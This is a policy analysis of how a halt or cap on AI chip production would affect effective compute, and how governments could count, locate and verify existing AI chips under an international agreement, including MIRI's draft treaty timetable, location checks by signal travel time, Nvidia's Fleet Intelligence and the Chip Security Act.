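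After a halt in production, constant attrition with a six-year service life would remove about 15 percent of capacity each year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year (6 × 0.85), and one year of progress would make up for almost eleven years of retirements. Effective compute would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than 18 percent a year.

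A fivefold gain in effective compute does not make AI five times as capable. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, frontier capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If chip production stopped, algorithmic progress would still add about 0.3 units a year. Chip retirements would subtract about 0.03 if the compute used in the largest training runs shrank along with the stock of chips. Progress would therefore continue at roughly half its previous pace.

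The sixfold estimate is rough, since the results ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year depending on which Llama family the slope came from. Ho and colleagues got a higher central figure of ninefold from the models with the best algorithms of their time, which are not always the most capable models.

Other estimates differ even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold per year. Such an estimate will be high if the first model to reach that capability used far more computation than it needed. It is still relevant to a secret project, which could aim for an existing capability instead of a new one.

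Small experiments suggest a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.) Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. This estimate excludes later stages of training and whatever companies keep secret, but gains at that rate would still far outpace the retirement of chips.

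In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that outside estimates of these models' training computation have typically been too high. Ho and colleagues' method would have understated algorithmic progress if outsiders also overestimated the training computation of the newest models in the data it used.

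Progress in pretraining has also sped up at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the company's figures on how well 13 models predict unfamiliar text from OpenAI's codebase. Prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. How much of this came from algorithms is unclear from the acceleration alone, since larger training runs and better data also reduce the error.

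Algorithms can also make old chips better at running existing models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This lets the same hardware produce about 1.6 to 2 times as much text. For a fleet with a six-year service life, such a gain would offset three to four years of retirements. Most large providers probably use the method already, so offsetting retirements after a future halt in chip production would require new improvements of this kind.

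The existing stock of chips could run a great deal of AI. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per second with a leading open model. The low figure applies to requests with very long inputs, which are typical of AI agents. World capacity to run a model of fixed size has been growing about 3.4-fold a year, mainly because of new hardware, and a halt in chip production would end that part of the growth. Demand for tokens has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so owners would still have plenty of uses for the remaining chips.

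### Whether algorithms would keep improving under a cap

These calculations assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a halt as they have during the boom. This may understate what a halt could achieve, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the relationship:

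speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Halving research compute while labor stays constant would slow progress to 73 percent of its former speed (0.5^0.45). If algorithms had been improving sixfold a year, they would then improve about 3.7-fold a year. With a six-year service life, the fleet would take 4.2 years to halve. If AI agents did all the research labor, and their number fell along with the number of chips, progress would slow to half its former speed, or about 2.4-fold a year. Both rates are well above the 18 percent a year needed to offset retirements.

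The formula may understate the slowdown. It assumes that a constant amount of research produces a constant rate of progress, but good ideas may become harder to find. The sixfold rate of algorithmic progress was measured while research budgets were also multiplying, and nobody has observed the rate when budgets are flat or falling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

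Some improvements also depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from training at larger scales, where such designs help more, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed that gains were equal at every scale.

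Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this effect would slow progress at a fixed scale but expects it to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain can come from larger scale. He is guessing about the companies' methods and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

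Developers could also maintain their research compute for a time as their stock of chips shrinks. They now use a large share of their chips to serve customers and could move some of them to experiments. If a company doubled the share of its chips used for research, its research compute would stay at or above the starting level for 4.2 years. This would be expensive because customers would pay more for scarce capacity, but a government running a secret project might not care.

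In its first few years, a production control would thus probably slow algorithmic progress but not come close to stopping it. Scher and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and do not rely on chip controls alone. Their draft agreement would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, with interviews and whistleblowers helping to verify compliance, and would let members change the limits on training runs later. They warn that algorithmic progress before an agreement takes effect could make models trained at the permitted scale much more capable than today's models of that size.

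Anthropic's disclosure started a related argument on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, calls it really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances, assuming that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computation, more unregistered clusters are large enough to do so. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the damage depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, and he guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations. Both positions are compatible with Kaplan's statement, which covers most but not all of the 2026 models.

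### Results for different service lives

The next table gives the main results for average service lives of four, seven and twelve years, assuming constant attrition. Caps are set at the previous year's output, and stocks are in H100-equivalents (8-bit).

| Policy and result | 4 years | 7 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt: time until half the stock remains | 2.8 years | 4.9 years | 8.3 years |
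| Halt: time until a tenth remains | 9.2 years | 16.1 years | 27.6 years |
| Halt at 42 million: time to return to 20 million | 3.0 years | 5.2 years | 8.9 years |
| Cap of 13 million a year, starting at 20 million: final stock | 52 million | 91 million | 156 million |
| Cap of 26 million a year, starting at 42 million: final stock | 104 million | 182 million | 312 million |
| Cap of 13 million a year: unregistered share after five years | 13% | 17% | 20% |
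| Registration only, stock tripling yearly: unregistered share after three years | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Halt with sixfold algorithmic progress: yearly growth in effective compute | 4.7-fold | 5.2-fold | 5.5-fold |

Service life has the largest effect on the hardware results of a halt or a cap. The waiting times and final stocks are proportional to it, so both are three times as large with a service life of twelve years as with one of four. The pattern of retirement matters almost as much for the time until only a tenth of the chips remain. With an average life of six years, that takes 13.8 years under constant attrition but 5.9 years if all chips retire at the same age.

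Under registration alone, the unregistered share depends far more on the stock's growth rate than on the chips' service life. If chips last seven years, the unregistered share after three years is 2.4 percent when the stock triples each year and about 14 percent when it grows 1.7-fold a year.

The speed of algorithmic progress affects effective compute more than any other factor. Five years after production halts, a fleet whose chips last twelve years on average would have 2.3 times the capacity of one whose chips last four. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold over those five years, effective compute would end up 32 times as high.

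## Counting chips that already exist, and how exact the count must be

An inventory that covered 99 percent of the world's AI chips could still miss enough to train a frontier model in under a week. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) had been sold by the end of 2025, so the missing 1 percent would be about 200,000.

### Training time by cluster size

On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second:

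training time in seconds = operations needed ÷ (H100-equivalents × 10^15)

At this rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach the limit in their draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in just under three hours. The missing 200,000 would reach 10^26 operations in about six days. That is enough to train a frontier model, as Anthropic's 2026 models show.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
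|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

The draft sets a tighter limit of 10^23 operations on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone may keep together outside monitored facilities, would reach that limit in about ten weeks.

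The six-day figure assumes that all 200,000 H100-equivalents work as one networked cluster. Clusters of that size are no longer unusual. xAI's two Memphis data centers together held more than twice as much at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. A cluster of 200,000 would be much harder to hide than to build. It would draw about 200 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues consider any site above 100,000 hard to hide because of its size and power supply.

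Most chips that the inventory missed by accident would probably be scattered among universities, small companies and resellers with no reason to pool them. A government that deliberately split its chips among smaller sites and linked them over long distances would be more worrying. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, pessimistically assume that training spread over several data centers will lose little efficiency. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. Both could be right, since distributed training could be efficient and still involve too many sites and people to stay hidden.

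With a limit as low as 10^24, the sites would not even need to be linked. Each of twenty separate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run on its own in little more than a day.

### How much error an agreement can tolerate

The same formula gives the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss. Completing 10^26 operations within a year takes about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.016 percent of the 2025 stock. Completing 10^24 operations in the same time takes only 32. An inventory of millions of privately traded devices is unlikely to be that exact.

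An agreement meant to stop single projects therefore cannot depend on the count alone. Inspectors also have to look for places where missing chips could be running together. The count still helps, because a hidden cluster cannot be larger than the number of chips left unexplained. Koopmanschap and Barten use this reasoning to put a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster today. They think researchers could trace most chips to an owner but would be left with about a million they could not trace. That limit is too high to be reassuring, but a government inventory could lower it a great deal.

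A deal to destroy a percentage of each country's chips would require an accurate estimate of how many each country has. In an online exchange about such a deal between the US and China, one participant thought intelligence agencies could probably count a rival's chips to within 5 percent, because ordinary business records would exist and nobody would start hiding chips until late. Another replied that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50 percent. They doubted that either country's agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years, and thought China might reasonably distrust production records supplied by US chipmakers.

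The second participant also pointed out that deeper cuts require more accurate counts. Suppose a country has 100 chips and a deal requires it to destroy 90. If it hides 5 and keeps the 10 it is allowed, it has 15, which is 50 percent more than intended. If the deal only cut the stock to 50, hiding 5 chips would leave the country with 10 percent more than intended. If the deal cut the stock by 99 percent, hiding 5 would leave it with six times the intended number.

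Public estimates of China's chip stock fall far short of 5 percent accuracy. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. Five percent of that is 100,000, while the 90 percent interval for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million. Intelligence agencies may know far more than outside researchers, but there is no public evidence that they can count to within 5 percent. Counting American chips should be easier, since a few large companies own most of them and report their spending to investors.

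### Taking a baseline inventory

The obvious first step is to require everyone who owns more than a set amount of computing capacity to report each chip's model, serial number and location. Most large owners could probably do this from existing records. The requirement would also make it a violation to leave a cluster undeclared, even if its owner has done nothing else wrong.

Inspectors need a list of chips that doesn't come from the owners. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct past deliveries using several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, specialized firms such as Cerebras and Groq, and server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They expect that even classified government programs left some trace when they bought their chips.

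Records close to the factory are the most useful. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (They write "chips," but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents.) Most of the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Locations are harder to reconstruct, and at the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the total to particular data centers, though its list has grown considerably since.

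Chips are much harder to trace after a resale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts and supplied through companies without credentials. It also identified 50 diverted shipments, together worth about $13.4 million. At $40,000 a chip, that would be a few hundred GPUs, a tiny part of even the lowest estimate of smuggling. Investigators can use such searches to confirm that a route exists and identify some of the buyers, but not to measure the total number of smuggled chips well.

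After reconstructing deliveries, inspectors match them to declared sites and visit the sites to check that the chips are there. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could spot-check samples of the sales data without reading all of it. If 1.5 percent of the records were false, and a check always exposed a false record, a random sample of 200 would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.985^200). If only 0.1 percent were false, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing widespread fraud than small-scale fraud. It also cannot reveal a chip that was never recorded.

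What remains is a balance for each country:

chips unexplained = chips delivered − proven retirements − proven exports − chips found

Take an invented country whose suppliers delivered 1,000,000 chips. Its owners can prove that they retired 30,000 and exported 120,000, and inspectors find 835,000:

1,000,000 − 30,000 − 120,000 − 835,000 = 15,000 chips unexplained

If all 15,000 missing chips were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 19 hours. But most of the gap may have an ordinary explanation. Inspectors might find 7,000 of the chips in a distributor's warehouse and learn that another 4,000 were counted twice, once when the chipmaker sold them to a server builder and again when the server builder sold them to a cloud company. An owner might say it scrapped another 3,000 but have no proof. That leaves 1,000 chips unexplained, or 4,000 if inspectors don't accept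 the owner's claim.

Small errors in the large totals greatly change the number of missing chips. If the delivery total were 1 percent too high, 10,000 of the 15,000 missing chips would never have existed. If it were 1 percent too low, 25,000 would be missing. Smuggling can also make the count of missing chips too low. If 5,000 of the chips that inspectors found had been smuggled in, and so were absent from the delivery records, the true number of missing chips would be 20,000.

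Serial numbers solve much of this problem. By comparing lists chip by chip, inspectors can see that 5,000 of the chips they find were never delivered to that country, and that 20,000 delivered chips are missing. They also learn who last bought each missing chip, so they know whom to question first. Estimates based on revenue, like those behind most public figures for the world's stock, cannot be used this way because they don't identify individual chips.

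### The register and timetable in MIRI's draft

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to locate and inventory all covered chip clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit is meant to hinder illegal training spread over many small groups of chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on the same task. Three ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would therefore be covered.

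By the same deadline, each country would have to give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to announce transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken or surplus chip would still count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction. That rule would stop owners from removing hidden chips from the count by claiming to have scrapped them, but it wouldn't help with chips they claim to have scrapped before the agreement.

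Groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer may stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them or moves them to avoid monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even this threshold will be hard to enforce. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

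Appendix D turns this into a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break the rules soonest. The table also lists the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for each cluster size.

| Clusters above (H100e) | Under monitoring by | Most useful to domestic authorities | Most useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, interviews | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, black market monitoring, whistleblowers |
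| 1,000 | Day 10 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, black market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Day 100 | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews, paying owners to hand over chips, sting operations, black market monitoring | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, black market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, paying owners to hand over chips, sting operations, black market monitoring | Mandatory reports, sales records, black market monitoring, whistleblowers |

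On the first day, officials would go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. These sites could mostly keep operating. By day 10, authorities would have used sales networks and interviews with construction and maintenance workers to find clusters of more than 1,000 chips. By day 100, they would be moving the smaller clusters into secure facilities, and international inspectors would accompany all major transfers. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years. Meanwhile, foreign inspectors would concentrate on secret government projects.

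Article V requires a full inventory in 120 days, but Appendix D allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters. Under the appendix, owners are expected to have reported all of these clusters by day 100, so one way to reconcile the deadlines is to treat the 120-day inventory as a declaration that authorities then have two years to check. An actual treaty would need to make this explicit, because otherwise nearly every country would be in violation by the fifth month.

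Scher and colleagues chose these dates by judgment, and nobody has tested them. The timetable depends on governments having located clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, prepared secure facilities and trained their staff before the agreement starts. "Day 1" is the day that monitoring of known sites begins.

The third stage looks the most ambitious. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100-equivalents draw. To visit every one by day 100, inspectors would need to make 100 to 300 visits a day. Many of these sites contain no AI chips, and sales records would rule out a large number, but false declarations are most likely at the sites nobody visits.

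Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips quickly, even though most clusters will take longer. To support this, they fitted a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, to data on known AI supercomputers. Small clusters are less likely to appear in such data, so the share of chips left for the slow final stages could be larger than the fitted curve implies. The expectation is still reasonable, given how much capacity five US companies own.

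Algorithms could also improve a great deal during a two-year search. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster of 16 H100s could do as much at the end of the search as 144 could have done at the beginning. Their draft restricts research to try to prevent such gains. They also mention a slower alternative that would allow 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. This would give intelligence agencies time to build up their search, but it would also give countries more time to hide chips.

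### Finding data centers that nobody declared

Data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 megawatts of heat, although its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning units.

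Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The number comes largely from one test, in which an image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. Nobody had tried to disguise the data centers in the test, however. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

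Electricity records can also help find data centers, which draw about the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminum smelters and similar plants to check that nobody had secretly converted them into data centers. Such inspections would be practical for the few hundred largest electricity users in a country, but a site with 100 H100-equivalents would blend in with millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

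Open researchers combine several kinds of evidence to find data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as an independent check on public listings, which vary in completeness and accuracy. Epoch AI also uses land use maps and gas turbine permits, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But finding a site does not reveal how many chips it contains. Epoch AI estimates capacity from cooling equipment, and TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. An inspector would have to go inside to complete the count. Underwater sites may pose a further problem, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they are to detect.

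Verification researchers disagree about how small a hidden site inspectors need to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues want rules that also cover small data centers, because they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites. If that assumption is right, a search that ignores sites smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents leaves a serious gap.

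Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers and checking what known ones do as separate goals. They describe six largely independent approaches to verification. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would have to depend heavily on the human sources to find existing chips at undeclared sites, since they cannot attach a device to a chip they haven't found.

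Those sources need little new technology, and governments could start using them soon. Baker and colleagues call the sources' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. They regard satellite images as a less robust supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten give satellites a larger role, partly because they ask what a search can find when nobody is hiding anything. Harack and colleagues are closer to Baker and colleagues, and think that a country acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of what the rival's computers are doing.

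*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the same lead author, shows why the search must be planned from the start. Nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The stronger systems that replaced them have no known major failures, though some could have gone undetected. Baker recommends building a system for AI early, even if it is incomplete, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

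### Estimates of how much would stay hidden

The most specific recent estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. They would find most of these chips in giant data centers and trace the others through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan for a podcast, say that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare.

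The 98.5 percent is the share of chips that the search would find, and the 99 percent describes where the chips are now, before anyone has a reason to move them. Neither figure is the probability of detecting a hidden data center. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The closest thing to an estimate of the probability of detection is MIRI's unquantified judgment that an illegal distributed project would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

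If the 98.5 percent figure is right and China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be 30,000. Networked together, these could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days, or 10^24 in under ten hours. The American stock is several times larger, so a project using the missing 1.5 percent of it would be faster still.

Missing some chips in the count is acceptable under Plan A because the plan lets approved projects keep growing. In the version of the scenario with a covert project, that project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029. Alexander reports the planners' calculation that a secret project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The same gap in the count would be unacceptable under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which leaves no large lawful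 projects to stay ahead of a secret one.

### Why the count should start early

Companies keep fairly honest records today because they need them for ordinary business. A cloud company needs serial numbers for warranties and repairs, and a distributor needs invoices to get paid. Once owners expect a treaty to limit or confiscate their chips, some will have a reason to falsify these records. They could report working chips as scrapped, sell them to a shell company, or divide a large cluster into groups of 16. Governments could do the same on a larger scale and tell their own inspectors to ignore it.

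Scher and colleagues think large secret government data centers probably do not exist yet, but they warn that this may change as governments come to see AI as a matter of national power. If the count begins before then, missing chips can be treated mostly as a bookkeeping problem, but if it begins later, every gap is possible evidence of a secret project, and the same 15,000 unexplained chips become much harder to dismiss.

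The stock also grows while governments negotiate. If sales followed their trend, factories added about 26 million H100-equivalents in the year to September 2026. If buyers diverted half a percent of a year's deliveries at that rate during the talks, they would hide 130,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty began. Monitoring at the factory could prevent this, even before countries agreed on anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden capacity only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins.

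Starting early can cause alarm, because a government that suddenly demands every serial number signals that a treaty may be coming. It could reduce the alarm by using existing powers that serve another purpose. Export controls give the United States a reason to require manufacturers to keep delivery records for each chip and copy them to a government archive. China could require the same of Huawei. Neither country would have to show its archive to the other until they reached an agreement, and each would then have a list that was much harder to rewrite. Each would still have to check samples of the other's list against chips on site before trusting it.

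## Controlling chips that already exist

Finding a chip does not give a government control over it. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware, so nobody should be able to stop them remotely. To restrain an existing chip, a government has to add software or hardware, move the chip to where inspectors can watch it, switch it off, buy it, or cut off something it needs.

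### Location checks by signal travel time

The least intrusive option is a software update that confirms roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

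A reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Suppose a company says its GPUs are in Singapore when they are on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometers away. Their replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds, and closer to 20 through optical fiber, where light travels more slowly. The company could delay the replies to make the chips look farther away, but it could not make them look nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) therefore considers the method harder to fake than GPS, although much less precise.

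The signature matters because without it, any computer left in Singapore could respond in place of the missing GPU. A computer could still do this if someone copied the key out of the chip.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends timing checks as the most robust method, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. The researchers expect a "feasible but non-trivial cost." One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. GPS, video inspections and inventory software were not secure enough to qualify.

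CSET also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. Several are worse for existing chips. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a chip can respond to a check only when it is switched on and connected, so the method reveals little during shipping and storage. The 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that were probably awaiting installation at the end of 2025 could not have responded.

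Controlling existing chips also requires a record of where each one is supposed to be. CSET would have a single body keep that record, even when a chip changes hands several times. For chips sold years ago, the record would have to start with a baseline inventory.

Supporters of the method put its accuracy at about 50 miles. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but the check would miss a chip moved from a monitored data center to a secret one across town.

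### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia introduced a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses these data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. The service can also use Nvidia's attestation system, in which a GPU proves cryptographically that it is genuine and runs approved firmware.

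The service works with three generations of Nvidia chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, attestation works only on the last two. Blackwell's B200s and B300s supplied about 35 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2025, so attestation did not cover most of the stock at that time. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips would each need a system from their own designer. Working prototypes of timing checks exist for the H100, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, so Nvidia could probably extend location checks to older chips.

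Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 19.3 million accelerators that the five largest designers had sold by September 2025, or roughly six days of Nvidia's expected 2026 output.

Coverage is low partly because Nvidia made the service optional at launch, and GPUs run well without it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The neoclouds could then verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, audits them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition, under which cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

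These conditions work on owners who want more chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install the tool if that helped customers get approved (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

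An owner who needs nothing more from Nvidia can refuse, and so can anyone holding smuggled chips. If an agreement halted chip production, Nvidia could no longer offer new chips, which are its main means of persuading owners.

### The Chip Security Act and chips already sold

A law could replace Nvidia's conditions with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The original bill required advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a Supermicro co-founder for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips.

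By July, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's objections. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that describes this as a significant endorsement. The act had still not become law.

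The House committee's text would probably not cover most chips already sold. Its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" to or within a foreign country, so the duty seems to begin when a chip moves or changes hands. The clause would probably not apply to a GPU that a Malaysian company bought in 2025 and keeps where it is, but it would apply if the company later sold the GPU to a neighbor.

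The clause does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone since 2022. Congress wrote the bill to catch smugglers, who have to move chips across borders. An agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover the chips that stay in the United States.

The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the basic requirement. Dean forecasts that factories will make 60 million H100-equivalents (measured by total processing performance) in 2027. If 28 percent of them left the United States or never entered it, as in recent years, nearly 17 million could reach foreign buyers before a rule imposed at the end of that year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, according to Rehman. These are upper limits because the department could move faster.

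The bill also lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including audits at the buyer's site, so it would not necessarily lead to timing checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits are described as "periodic" and need not be a surprise, so a dishonest owner would have time to move chips beforehand. Another provision would allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Those records could later save inspectors much of the work of a baseline inventory.

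### Privacy and security

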